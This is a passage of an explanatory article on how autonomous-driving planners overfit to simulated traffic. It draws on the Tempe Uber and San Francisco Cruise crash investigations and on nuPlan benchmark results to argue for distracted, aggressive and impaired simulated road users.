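# Overfitting to the Simulator in Autonomous-Driving Tests, and the Case for Varied, Distracted and Impaired Simulated Road Users

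## How driving software is tested in simulation, and how it can overfit

Automated driving software processes data from a vehicle's sensors, predicts how nearby traffic will move, and uses a planner to choose a path and speed. Some planners follow rules that engineers wrote by hand. Others are driving policies, learned rules that map what the vehicle observes to what it does. Developers test both kinds mostly in simulation, where programs replace the road, the car and the people around it. The simulated car that the software drives is the tested vehicle (research papers call it the ego vehicle), and every other driver, cyclist or pedestrian is a simulated road user.

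Driving software overfits to the simulator when its good performance depends on patterns in the simulator that real roads lack. For example, if simulated drivers always brake for a car that cuts in front of them, a planner that cuts in will score well, but a driver who is looking at a phone may not brake.

### Why developers simulate

In principle a developer could simply count crashes on real roads. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how long that would take. If $F$ is the chance of a failure in any one mile, then $R = 1 - F$ is the chance of completing the mile without one, and $R^n$ is the chance of $n$ clean miles in a row. To state with confidence $C$ that the true rate is no higher than $F$, the developer needs

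$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(R)}$$

miles without a failure. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. With that rate and a confidence of 95 percent, $n$ comes to 275 million miles. Over such a distance a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about three deaths on average, and would get through with none only one time in twenty. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover it.

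That case requires the fewest miles, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, during which it would record about 96 deaths. This would take the same hundred cars about 400 years. Injuries and minor crashes are far more common, so a few million miles can be enough for those.

Fleets have grown a good deal since 2016. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, 50 million of them in the previous three months, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. This is almost exactly RAND's lower figure, but the miles were not free of deaths, and Clubic noted that Waymo still has too few of them to report fatal crashes separately.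 In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after being hit by an oncoming car, the news site Tucson.com reported in *Data* (2026). Nothing in that account blames the Waymo, but RAND's formula includes deaths regardless of who caused them. At 50 million miles a quarter, 8.8 billion miles would take more than forty years, and the software would change many times in that period.

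*Data-driven Traffic Simulation*, a review by Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023), gives more practical reasons for simulating. Road tests are slow and expensive, testers can't control the conditions, and immature software endangers other people. A closed test track is safer but lacks the unexpected hazards and other drivers that make real roads hard. In simulation, a developer can run the same near miss a thousand times and change one detail at a time.

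A simulated mile still counts for less than a real one. VentureBeat reported that the industry has simulated tens of billions of miles, well beyond the 8.8 billion in RAND's harder case. But RAND's formula assumes that each mile is a sample of the traffic the vehicle will meet, and simulated miles satisfy that assumption only to the extent that the simulator resembles real traffic.

### The parts of a simulator

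A driving simulator has up to four main parts. The map holds the lanes, junctions and road edges, and changing elements such as traffic signals. The vehicle physics turns steering and acceleration into movement. Many research simulators use a simple model for this, the kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel and ignores skidding.

Sensor images are the part that simulators most often leave out. CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, renders camera images, so the software must recognise a pedestrian before it can brake for one. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator without images for its driving tests. This simulator gives the planner the exact state of the 31 nearest road users, including any that a parked van would hide from a real camera. Omitting images makes the simulation far faster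 but tests only part of the driving software.

The traffic model controls how simulated road users move, including pedestrians as well as cars. CARLA has a built-in pedestrian model. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) proposes a learned replacement and compares the two by how often the pedestrian crosses successfully, fails to cross, or collides with a car. CARLA's own traffic program controls the cars in that comparison, so the learned pedestrian is tested among artificial drivers.

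### Closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares the software's output with a recording of a human driver. At each moment, the planner proposes a path and the test measures how far it lies from the path the driver took, but the proposal does not affect the recording. In a closed-loop test, the planner observes the scene and chooses an action, then the physics model moves the tested vehicle and the traffic model moves everyone else. The next step, often a tenth of a second later, starts from the result, so a slight drift towards the kerb carries over from one step to the next.

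A planner can score well in open-loop tests and still drive unsafely once its own actions have consequences. Most recorded driving is straight, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), so a planner that just keeps its current speed stays close to the recording and can get a low error. The most important evidence about overfitting therefore comes from closed-loop tests, which need some way of moving the other road users.

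### Log replay

The simplest way to simulate other road users is log replay, in which they repeat movements recorded from real people and do not react to the tested vehicle. This becomes a problem when the tested vehicle drives differently from the recorded driver. Suppose the human driver crossed a junction at 12 metres per second and the tested vehicle, being more careful, slows to 8. The car that followed the human at a safe distance repeats its recorded movements and hits the tested vehicle from behind.

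Benchmarks deal with this by counting at-fault collisions, meaning those that their rules attribute to the tested vehicle. Under the rules that Distelzweig and colleagues apply, a collision in which the tested vehicle is hit from behind counts only if it was changing lanes. Contact with a pedestrian or cyclist always counts, although the pedestrians and cyclists in their simulator replay recorded movements and so cannot get out of the way.

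### Hand-written rules and the Intelligent Driver Model

Simulated drivers who follow rules do react. The rule that most planning benchmarks use is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its gap to the car ahead. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced it to explain traffic jams on German freeways. In its usual form, a speed term $p$ and a gap term $q$ reduce the maximum acceleration $a$:

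$$\text{acceleration} = a\,(1 - p - q), \qquad p = (v/v_0)^{\delta}, \qquad q = (s^*/s)^2$$

The gap term depends on $s^*$, the gap that the driver wants:

$$s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The table defines the symbols and gives example values. The six constants are the settings Distelzweig and colleagues used, and the speeds and the gap are made up.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
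|---|---|---|
| $v$ | speed of the car | 10 m/s |
| $\Delta v$ | its speed minus that of the car ahead | 2 m/s |
| $s$ | gap to the car ahead, bumper to bumper | 20 m |
| $s^*$ | gap the driver wants at this moment | from the formula |
| $v_0$ | speed the driver wants on an empty road | 15 m/s |
| $s_0$ | smallest gap, kept in standing traffic | 1 m |
| $T$ | time the driver wants to stay behind the car ahead | 1.5 s |
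| $a$ | maximum acceleration | 1.0 m/s² |
| $b$ | comfortable braking | 2.0 m/s² |
| $\delta$ | how sharply acceleration fades near $v_0$ | 4 |

The desired gap is $1 + 10 \times 1.5 + (10 \times 2)/(2\sqrt{2})$, or 23.1 metres, about 3 metres more than the 20 available. The speed term is $(10/15)^4 = 0.20$ and the gap term is $(23.1/20)^2 = 1.33$. The acceleration is therefore $1.0 \times (1 - 0.20 - 1.33) = -0.53$ m/s², which is light braking.

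If the car ahead is standing still, $\Delta v$ is 10, the wanted gap jumps to 51.4 metres and the formula gives −5.8 m/s². Steady braking at 2.5 m/s² would have been enough to stop within 20 metres. Treiber and colleagues deliberately designed simulated drivers to brake harder than necessary in an emergency until the situation is under control again, and they list accident-free behaviour among the model's advantages.

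The simplicity of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is an advantage for studying traffic jams. Simulations with identical cars in a single lane, varying only the desired time gap $T$, reproduced the main features of several real traffic breakdowns. But the model omits obvious features of the people a driverless car will meet. Its formula uses the true gap and the true closing speed at every instant, with no reaction time, so an IDM driver never looks away or misjudges a gap. It also never swerves, because the formula contains no steering; in benchmarks the car just follows the centre of its lane. A real driver who glances at a phone for two seconds at 10 metres per second travels 20 metres before touching the brake, and no choice of the model's six constants will reproduce that behaviour.

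In *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), two of whom helped invent the model, acknowledged that traditional traffic models assume rational drivers programmed to avoid collisions, and that the collisions that do occur lack "explanatory or predictive power". They argued that a simulation of traffic safety would have to describe human perception and reaction, including their weaknesses, and they knew of no general way to do this. They did make some drivers more hurried or patient than others by giving them different constants, and let those constants shift as a driver grew frustrated in a jam, but all the drivers had perfect eyesight.

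### Learned models

Some traffic models learn their behaviour from recorded driving. SMART, one of the models in the study by Distelzweig and colleagues, splits recordings into half-second movements and learns to predict each road user's next movement, much as a language model predicts the next word. On a standard measure of realism, it scored 0.74 in the study's busier scenes, compared with 0.67 for IDM and 0.80 for the human recordings. Other models learn through self-play, in which copies of the policy being trained drive every vehicle in the simulation.

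A traffic model that is realistic on average can still be unrealistic in a test. Learned traffic models usually control every vehicle in the scene, but in a test an outside planner controls one of them and may behave in ways that were absent from the model's training data. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) found existing models biased towards scenes in which they control every vehicle. *AutoWorld* (2026) tested the same rule-based planner with two traffic models. The planner's vehicle collided with simulated road users at a rate of 34.5 percent under a model called Nexus and 10.5 percent under AutoWorld's own model. Since the planner was the same, most of the collisions under Nexus came from the traffic, and a developer would have learned little about the planner from them.

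Drunk or sleeping drivers are presumably rare in recorded driving data, so a model that imitates the data well will rarely simulate one.

### What overfitting to the simulator means

Call a piece of driving software $\pi$, and let a situation include the road layout, the starting positions and the way the other road users behave. $F_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$ is the share of situations in which the software fails when the simulator supplies them, and $F_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ is the share when real roads do. Overfitting to the simulator is the gap between the two:

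$$G(\pi) = F_{\text{real}}(\pi) - F_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$$

The gap is positive when the software fails more often on the road than in simulation, and negative when it fails less often. Ziyuan Zhong, a researcher at Columbia University, told VentureBeat that some errors simulators find are artefacts of the simulation, while real errors go undetected because nobody thought to simulate them.

Part of any gap between a planner's simulated and real-world performance may not come from overfitting. An easy simulator inflates every planner's score, but if it inflated them all equally, developers could still use the scores to rank planners. The dangerous part of the gap differs between planners and grows as developers optimize for the score. It can arise in three ways.

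One way driving software can overfit is through training. A policy that learns by trial and error in the simulator encounters the same traffic model millions of times, and Distelzweig and colleagues worry that it can learn to exploit that model's particular dynamics. For example, if the tested vehicle cuts in 8 metres ahead of an IDM car while both travel at 10 m/s, the IDM formula makes that car brake at 3.2 m/s², immediately and every time. The policy is rewarded for getting ahead, so it learns to rely on other drivers yielding.

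A planner can overfit to the simulator through selection, even if it does no learning there. A team writes several versions by hand, keeps the one with the best simulated score, fixes the failures found in simulation, and repeats. If one version waits for a proper gap and another pushes in, and the simulated drivers always make room, the team will keep the version that pushes in. Holding back some scenes for a final check, the usual protection in machine learning, does not help when the same traffic model controls the drivers in those scenes.

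The last route is approval, where the problem can arise even if the software has not changed. A company or regulator takes a low $F_{\text{sim}}$ as evidence of a low $F_{\text{real}}$ and allows the vehicle onto the road. The error is in this inference, and it includes the whole gap between $F_{\text{sim}}$ and $F_{\text{real}}$, even the part that tuning did not cause. More varied traffic in training does not fix this by itself. The approver needs some independent comparison between the simulator and the road.

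### Images and physics, or traffic

Different parts of the simulator can cause the gap, and they need different remedies. In work described by VentureBeat, University of Geneva researchers moved three publicly available lane-keeping systems from the simulator to a real test track. The systems failed there, which the researchers attributed to unrealistic images and a poor representation of the uncertainty in sensors and surroundings. Lane keeping can fail even when there are no other drivers, so the natural remedies for this kind of overfitting are better rendering, realistic sensor noise and more accurate tyre models.

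Even with perfect images of the car behind, a planner that has learned to cut in could still be wrong about what that car's driver will do. The remedy for overfitting to the traffic model is to simulate road users who behave in more of the ways that people do. Weisong Shi, a computer scientist then at Wayne State University, told VentureBeat that simulators should include distracted and inattentive pedestrians.

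### Distracted, aggressive and impaired road users

A behaviour type is a category of road-user conduct, such as attentive driving, which is roughly what IDM describes. Distracted people have their attention away from the road, because of a phone, a passenger or a daydream, and react late or not at all, though they may be able to react in time. Aggressive people see the situation and deliberately accept a smaller safety margin by speeding, following closely or forcing their way in. Alcohol, drugs or fatigue have reduced impaired people's abilities, so they react more slowly, judge distance and speed less accurately, and may wander in their lane. Cyclists and pedestrians can also be distracted, aggressive or impaired, and one person can be more than one of these.

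An IDM driver with a high $v_0$ and a short $T$ roughly approximates an aggressive driver without changes to the formula. Simulating a distracted driver requires withholding information from the driver for a while. Simulating an impaired driver requires delay, errors in perceived distance and speed, and unsteady steering, none of which the IDM formula includes.

Once a simulator can produce these types, the developer has a failure rate for each and needs to combine them. Marginalising means averaging the result over all behaviour types, each counted by its exposure weight, the share of real encounters in which it occurs. In symbols,

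$$F(\pi) = \sum_b w_b\,F(\pi \mid b), \qquad \sum_b w_b = 1$$

where $b$ runs over the behaviour types, $w_b$ is the exposure weight of type $b$, and $F(\pi \mid b)$ is the failure rate in encounters with that type. Combinations such as a tired driver on the phone need a type of their own, so that each encounter counts once. Because some weights are very small, developers often use importance sampling, which simulates rare cases more often than they occur and then weights each result down to correct for it.

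A test that uses only attentive IDM traffic is a special case of the formula, with a weight of one on attentive driving and zero on everything else. Correcting it requires both realistic weights and realistic failure rates $F(\pi \mid b)$. The weights have to come from traffic, because crash statistics overrepresent drivers who crash more often. In the older American figures that Kalra and Paddock cite, alcohol played a part in 41 percent of fatal crashes, though drunk drivers make up a far smaller share of traffic. The failure rates have to come from simulated people who make the kinds of mistakes real people make. If the simulated drunk driver is only an IDM car with a different headway, an accurate weight for drunk driving will not make the average any more informative.

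## Two crashes, in Tempe and San Francisco

Two well-documented crashes show what can happen when people do something that driving software does not account for. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a woman whom another car had just hit, then dragged her along the street.

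### Tempe: a woman crossing away from a crosswalk

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its final report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph on a dry, lit road shortly before ten at night. Uber's fleet had covered the route about 50,000 times. An employee, called the safety operator, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

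The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how Uber's software predicted movement. The software first classified each object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other", meaning unknown, and used the class to determine the object's goal. The goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a lane was normally to continue along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. The software then predicted a path from the object's goal and earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the object's class changed.

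The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a path from their measured speed as long as it kept recognising them as pedestrians.

The car's radar picked the woman up 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough for the car to stop. The software then classified her as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none; not in the Volvo's way |
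| 5.2 | unknown | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown | switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown | standing still, partly in the Volvo's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | along the Volvo's lane |

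None of these predictions had a person walking across the road. Even 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software finally detected an emergency, it was predicting a bicycle travelling along the Volvo's lane.

By then the car could no longer stop in time within the limits Uber had set. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s². At that rate a car doing 43 mph needs about 27 metres to stop, and the Volvo had roughly 22 left. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. If full braking could not prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard to reduce the impact, but would only sound an alert and begin to slow gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

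The woman unexpectedly crossed the road at night, away from a crosswalk, in front of a car whose headlights she could have seen. Her blood contained no alcohol but 2.126 micrograms of methamphetamine per millilitre, which the NTSB considered a strong sign of impairment. Investigators couldn't tell whether she had not seen the car, had misjudged its speed or had expected it to brake. They concluded only that drugs might have affected her perception and judgement.

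Uber's software design made no provision for pedestrians, drugged or sober, crossing away from a crosswalk. Yet the company trained its safety operators to watch for such people, using motorised dummies on a closed course. Operators told investigators that they also met them on the road, "routinely" according to one chapter of the NTSB's report and "occasionally" according to another. Either way, the exposure weight of this behaviour is well above zero.

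A simulated pedestrian would have exposed the gap only by crossing the road between junctions without stopping. If the pedestrian had watched for cars and stopped at the edge of the lane, the car would have passed safely despite the same faulty prediction, just as simulated drivers who always brake can hide a reckless cut-in. Impairment matters here because an impaired pedestrian is less likely to prevent a collision when the software makes a mistake.

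The simulated pedestrian would also have had to be hard to recognise. A simulator without sensor images might have labelled her a pedestrian throughout, and Uber's software might then have predicted her path correctly from her walking speed. Reproducing the failure would require realistic sensor data or deliberate errors in the labels. The Tempe crash was partly a failure of perception, which more varied pedestrian behaviour alone might not have revealed.

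### The safety operator

Uber's design also depended on the person behind the wheel to notice danger and take over in an emergency. According to records from a video service, her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked down again six seconds before the impact, looked up with about one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman.

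The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, with Uber's weak safety culture among the contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start reacting. But it cited research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse at it as the automation fails less often. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. A simulated test of the car and its operator together would have needed an operator who sometimes looks away for five seconds.

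Uber stopped road testing the day after the crash. It resumed that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, could predict that a pedestrian would cross between junctions, and braked hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. Uber also left on Volvo's emergency braking, which it had previously disabled during automated driving.

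Two simulations after the crash suggest that these changes would have helped. Volvo tested its standard emergency braking against 20 versions of the woman's walk, varying her speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. But Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. Uber replayed the recorded sensor data through its new software, which would have started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Both simulations covered one crash whose details the engineers already knew, so software that does well in them could still fail with a pedestrian who hesitates or turns back.

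### San Francisco: a crash in the next lane

After the second crash, Cruise (2024) published an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and then stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

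She did not appear to look towards the Nissan. Its driver hit her at about 22 mph without braking first, and later fled. The impact carried her onto the Nissan's roof and then threw her into the robotaxi's lane, where she landed 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi reached her. The robotaxi sent its first braking command a quarter of a second before contact, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped. It set off again almost at once to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

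The crash happened partly because the woman crossed against the signal and stopped in a live lane, and the Nissan's driver failed to brake for her. The driver then fled, which drew much of the attention afterwards but did not affect what the robotaxi did. The robotaxi made two separate errors, one before it hit her and one after.

The robotaxi's earlier error was failing to consider that the Nissan might hit the woman. It was tracking both, and nearly two seconds before they collided, its predictions were already consistent with a collision between them. But according to Exponent, the software checked only whether either would cross the robotaxi's planned path. In effect, it assumed that a conflict in the next lane would not spread to its own.

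Exponent wrote that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the robotaxi's software had reacted to the Nissan's crash, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. The safety researcher Koopman (2024) disagreed, arguing in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the robotaxi had time to stop. Exponent's own figures support him. They put the last moment for a braking command at 0.78 seconds before contact, just as the woman landed, and the Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that. That was more than enough time for software that slowed down for a crash beside it, but it left little or no time to spare for a human driver, who may need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night.

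The later error was in locating the woman. The collision system used the last tracked positions of nearby objects to work out which side of the car had been hit. The woman was lying so low and close that the relevant laser sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the system classified the collision as a side impact. The robotaxi would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but its response to a side impact was to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but a map error mislabelled the lane's edge, so it kept going. It stopped only because the software registered the resistance of the woman's body against the wheels as a loss of driving ability.

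A simulator could have exposed the first error only if its road users could hit each other. An IDM driver who treats a pedestrian as the obstacle ahead will brake for her, so the simulated Nissan would need a driver who fails to react. The simulator would also have to model the impact well enough to throw the pedestrian into another lane. Exposing the second error would require realistic blind spots close to the car and a simulation that continues after the collision, because a test that ends at first contact would never reach the pullover.

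The robotaxi's behaviour before the crash is much simpler to test. While the woman was in its lane, the robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. That prediction was correct, but Koopman points out that if she had noticed the Nissan, she might have run back towards the pavement, across the robotaxi's path. A simulated pedestrian who sometimes turns back would test whether it is safe to speed up in this way. If the pedestrian always finished crossing, speeding up would look safe. Real pedestrians do move suddenly. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the road in Santa Monica.

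Cruise's main technical fix changed what its cars do after a collision. In November 2023 it recalled the software of 950 vehicles and told NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, that the updated software would have kept the robotaxi stationary after it hit the woman. As Cruise described it, the recall did not cover the failure to anticipate a crash in the next lane. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because, according to the state, Cruise had not disclosed that the car dragged her. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24 percent of its workforce.

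### What had the companies simulated?

Nobody can show that either system had overfitted to its simulator without knowing what the company had simulated before the crash. The NTSB's technical report on Tempe mentions only the simulation that Uber ran afterwards. Quinn Emanuel and Exponent both excluded Cruise's wider safety processes from their work. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2024) noted that Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted and that the firm is known for working with defendants.

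These documents are therefore compatible with two histories. Uber may never have simulated a pedestrian crossing between junctions, or it may have tuned its software until it passed tests with thousands of such pedestrians, all of whom stopped for cars. Only the second would be overfitting, and the crash would have looked the same either way. The documents do show that each system's predictions left out a behaviour, which was crossing away from a crosswalk in Tempe and a collision between two other road users in San Francisco.

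Cruise's internal discussions suggest one way behaviour can stay missing from simulation. Koopman notes that staff called the San Francisco scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", and he warns developers not to let their sense of what is reasonable override methodical safety engineering. That exact sequence of events must have a tiny exposure weight, but people end up where they were not predicted to be for many other reasons, such as tripping, turning back or dodging another car. A developer who gives each of these its own behaviour type could dismiss them one at a time as too rare to simulate, even if together they are common enough to matter.

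## nuPlan, a benchmark with one model of traffic

The crash investigations do not establish what Uber and Cruise had simulated. Academic planners are easier to study, because researchers can run the same planner through the same scenes and change only the traffic around it. Several groups have done this with nuPlan, a public benchmark from the robotaxi company Motional.

Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, built nuPlan from 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. They left out night driving and heavy rain, which would have made their automatic labels less reliable, and told the drivers to drive naturally and safely. In each 15-second test scene, the planner takes the human driver's place and makes a new plan ten times a second, using the exact positions of nearby road users rather than sensor images.

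A closed-loop test in nuPlan can use either log replay or IDM traffic. In IDM traffic, every car starts at its recorded position and speed and then follows the IDM formula. Pedestrians and cyclists replay their recordings in both cases, because Karnchanachari and colleagues considered their behaviour "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". A pedestrian in nuPlan therefore never hesitates or turns back in response to the tested vehicle.

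### The closed-loop score

Researchers often report nuPlan results on Val14, a set of 1,118 scenes of 14 types that Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, put together. Their *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions* (2023) lists the parts of the closed-loop score. Four of them are multipliers, which can wipe out the score for a scene, and the other four form a weighted average:

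| Measure | Role | Value |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision | multiplier | 0 with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist; 0.5 with a static object such as a traffic cone; otherwise 1 |
| Staying on the drivable area | multiplier | 0 or 1 |
| Driving against traffic | multiplier | 0 after more than 6 metres; 0.5 after more than 2; otherwise 1 |
| Making progress | multiplier | 0 below 20 percent of the human driver's progress; otherwise 1 |
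| Time to collision | weight 5 | 1 if it stays above 0.95 seconds; otherwise 0 |
| Progress | weight 5 | share of the human driver's progress, up to 1 |
| Speed limit | weight 4 | 0 to 1 |
| Comfort | weight 2 | 0 or 1 |

If $x_m$ are the multipliers and $x_k$ the measures with weights $w_k$, the score for a scene is

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \prod_m x_m \times \frac{\sum_k w_k x_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

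A planner that covers 90 percent of the human's distance and does everything else right gets $100 \times (5 + 4.5 + 4 + 2)/16$, or 97. If it also comes within 0.95 seconds of a collision, it gets 66, and if it hits a cyclist, it gets 0. The benchmark averages these scores over all scenes.

Like the at-fault rule, the time-to-collision measure leaves out vehicles behind the tested vehicle, so a planner loses no points for making the driver behind brake hard.

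The recorded human drive scores 94 on Val14 in log replay but 80 in IDM traffic. The driving is the same in both cases, but in IDM traffic the other cars are no longer where they were when the human drove, and the recording can't adjust to them.

### How PDM-Closed works

PDM-Closed is a planner with hand-written rules that Dauner and colleagues developed from the Intelligent Driver Model. Every tenth of a second it goes through the same steps:

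1. It searches the map for a sequence of lanes that leads to the goal, and takes their centreline as its basic path.
2. It forecasts that every nearby vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian will keep its present speed and direction. It treats a red light as a stationary obstacle.
3. It proposes 15 ways to drive the next four seconds. These combine five target speeds, from 20 to 100 percent of the speed limit, with three positions: on the centreline, a metre to the left and a metre to the right. The IDM formula sets the acceleration in each.
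4. It simulates all 15 with the same controller and vehicle physics that nuPlan uses.
5. It scores each result with a close copy of nuPlan's own score, including the same weights. It leaves out the speed limit, which the proposals already respect, and the 20 percent progress rule, because it can't know how far the human drove.
6. It picks the proposal with the highest score, or brakes as hard as it can if even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds.

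An early version of a related planner, PDM-Hybrid, won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. PDM-Hybrid adds a learned correction to PDM-Closed's path, but only beyond the next two seconds. The correction improved the planner's results in the open-loop part of the challenge but did not change how the car drove, because nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan.

### Why PDM-Closed suits nuPlan

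On Val14, PDM-Closed scores 92 in IDM traffic, while a plain IDM planner scores 77. Part of this success is unrelated to traffic, because PDM-Closed picks its path using copies of the benchmark's scoring method, controller and physics, an advantage no planner has on a real road.

The traffic suits it too. An IDM car stays in its lane and changes speed smoothly unless something is in its way, so a forecast that extends its present motion is often right. When Dauner and colleagues removed the forecast, the score fell by 6 points, compared with 4 when they removed the choice of speeds and 3 when they removed the choice of positions. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that constant-speed forecasts matched the movements of IDM cars more closely than LAformer, a learned model, did. They were also more accurate with learned traffic, though by a smaller margin. But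 the comparison covered only the next tenth of a second, and almost any car keeps its speed for that long.

PDM-Closed benefits from IDM traffic because no other vehicle cuts in front of it. It never changes lanes itself, so it can't exploit drivers who yield to a car that pulls in ahead of them.

Karnchanachari and colleagues warned that IDM traffic may give IDM planners an unfair advantage. Their results suggest the advantage is small, since their IDM planner scored 76 in IDM traffic and 73 in log replay. PDM-Closed scores 93 on Val14 in log replay, where recorded cars do change lanes, so IDM traffic can't be the main reason for its high score.

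Diffusion-Planner and PlanTF, which both learned to drive by imitating recorded humans, score lower in IDM traffic than in log replay. In the comparison by Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, Diffusion-Planner's score on Val14 falls from 89.87 in log replay to 82.80 in IDM traffic, and PlanTF's falls from 84.27 to 76.95. *CaRL* (2025) links such drops to training, because these planners learned from recorded traffic and then have to drive in IDM traffic. PDM-Closed's lead over Diffusion-Planner grows from 3 points in log replay to 9 in IDM traffic, mostly because Diffusion-Planner's score falls.

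### interPlan's unusual scenes

In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) doubted that a near-perfect nuPlan score meant much if a planner could get it without changing lanes. They first examined the 51 Val14 scenes in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. Twenty were simulation failures, in which the tested vehicle began off the road or too close to an obstacle, or an object suddenly appeared in front of it. In another eight, IDM cars did something unsafe, such as running a red light. In thirteen, the planner made a basic error, such as getting stuck at a stop line. The last ten were collisions, six with replayed pedestrians and four with IDM cars that ignored a vehicle in the next lane when the lanes were about to merge.

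A team that tried to raise PDM-Closed's score by fixing its worst scenes would thus be working around simulator faults more than half the time, and that work would not make the planner safer on a road.

The researchers then altered nuPlan's scenes to make 80 harder ones, called interPlan. In some, they added roadworks, crashed or parked cars, or pedestrians who step out near a bus stop as the tested vehicle approaches, and in others they moved the goal to another lane. They also changed the score to reward completed lane changes and to give no points to a vehicle that gets stuck behind an obstacle.

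PDM-Closed scored 92 on Val14 but 42 on interPlan, which was still the best result among the eight existing planners tested. On interPlan, it scored 74 for squeezing past parked cars, 18 at roadworks, 9 for overtaking through the oncoming lane and 0 at crash sites. It never reached the goal lane in the 30 lane-change scenes, but it still scored 62 on them because it drove safely in the wrong lane.

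This 50-point drop mostly reflects how few manoeuvres Val14 requires, rather than overfitting to IDM traffic. The cars in interPlan still follow IDM or a variant of it, and a planner that can't change lanes would fail these scenes in any traffic.

The scenes with pedestrians are more informative, because a planner can pass them just by braking. PDM-Closed scored 48 in these scenes and the plain IDM planner scored 66. In two of them, PDM-Closed planned too few seconds ahead to stop before the pedestrian, and in another it swerved around the pedestrians at speed instead of waiting. The difference in scores is uncertain because there are only ten such scenes, but it reverses the ranking on Val14, where PDM-Closed leads by 15 points.

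interPlan also varies the drivers. Besides the usual IDM cars, which brake as soon as the tested vehicle enters their lane, it has assertive ones that react only once the tested vehicle is completely in the lane. Hallgarten and colleagues tested an IDM planner with an added rule for changing lanes. It reached the goal lane about half the time and did well among the cautious cars, but some of its collisions happened because it wrongly expected cars approaching from behind to brake. One extra kind of driver was enough to expose that mistake.

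### nuPlan-R and its learned traffic

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, kept nuPlan's scenes and score but replaced the IDM cars. Their traffic comes from a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into plausible movements in small steps. The model controls only the vehicles that matter most to the tested vehicle. To choose them, the simulator gives each vehicle an interaction score

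$$I = w_d\,e^{-d/d_0} + w_v\,\frac{|v_{\text{rel}}|}{\max |v_{\text{rel}}|} + w_h\,(1 - |\cos\Delta\theta|)$$

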